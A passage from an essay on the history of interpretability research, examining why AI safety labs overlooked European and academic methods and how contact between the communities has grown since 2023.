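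The cost of training only partly explains the limited exchange over B-cos networks. Casper found it odd that AI safety researchers worked so little on models designed to be interpretable, because many of the techniques were simple and combined well with later analysis. He suggested that the community was small and still shared its founders' interests, and that researchers had little incentive to try new combinations because benchmarks were lacking. OpenAI has since trained weight-sparse transformers at considerable cost. So the hub labs are willing to pay for interpretable models, at least in small experiments, and could have afforded to convert a small model to the B-cos design.

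Access was a barrier for the European groups as well. Outside researchers cannot examine the activations of Claude or Gemini, so only the labs can test whether a method works on their largest models. The cost of training transcoders was another obstacle until the release of circuit-tracer. These barriers help to explain why European researchers were slow to use the labs' newest methods, but not why lab researchers overlooked published European methods.

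### Location and community membership

Many of the people who complained of neglect worked outside Europe, so distance alone probably does not explain the neglect. Saphra was at Harvard when she and Wiegreffe wrote their history, and Wiegreffe was in Seattle. Belinkov works at the Technion in Israel, and Andreas and Casper at MIT. A reader of Casper's post added that safety researchers seemed to have overlooked the work on causal abstraction that Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had done at Stanford, less than an hour's drive from San Francisco.

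Some Europeans did join the labs' programmes or projects. Hanna, from Amsterdam, helped to build circuit-tracer, and Rezaei Jafari, from Berlin, took part in MATS and wrote a paper with Nanda. At the University of Amsterdam, where diagnostic classifiers were developed, Bereska and Gavves wrote a review of mechanistic interpretability, which they presented as the first comprehensive one. The hub is also partly European, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

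Both contrasts suggest that belonging to the community mattered more than location. Andreas similarly wrote in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability seemed to differ from other interpretability mainly in "the authors' social network".

This inference rests on a handful of cases. Researchers who join a programme are likely to be interested in its methods already, so their success may owe as much to their choice of topic as to their contacts. The cases also differ, since Hanna mostly contributed to the labs' own method, whereas Rezaei Jafari brought a European one. The inference may also be circular, because anyone who defines the community by its social network will find that its members are in contact with one another.

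A fairer test would compare similar papers with and without such a connection. Two 2025 papers from Berlin are suitable because both used relevance propagation to find circuits. Only the paper by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had a co-author from a hub lab; Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues worked at Fraunhofer HHI. If circuits researchers later cite and use the first paper much more than the second, that would support the membership explanation, though differences between their methods would still complicate the comparison.

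### Growing contact since 2023

Contact between the two sides has increased. In 2023, the organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop invited circuits researchers to a panel, where they discussed the divide. The International Conference on Machine Learning held its first workshop on mechanistic interpretability in July 2024. By then the subject was well established at academic conferences. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample, 19% of papers concerned mechanistic interpretability and 18% concerned feature attribution or saliency maps, with some papers counted under both.

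Circuits researchers have also begun to publish at the natural language processing conferences they once avoided. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a paper at ACL 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for shared guidelines and continuous review of the field's experiments. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare.

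Attitudes to older methods have changed as well. Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. Barez and colleagues now trace the history of mechanistic interpretability back to studies of neural networks from the 1980s and early 1990s. They write that research communities that had worked separately on related questions have increasingly come together under the newer name. Their author list is an example, since it includes Saphra and Elazar as well as a researcher affiliated with Anthropic.

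Some of the contact still depends on invitations. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes an invitation-only meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised for academic and industry researchers in August 2025. Potts published his contribution beforehand so that others could discuss it. A commenter on Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) repeated an old complaint, asking why accounts of the field's history still left out most research on explainable AI.
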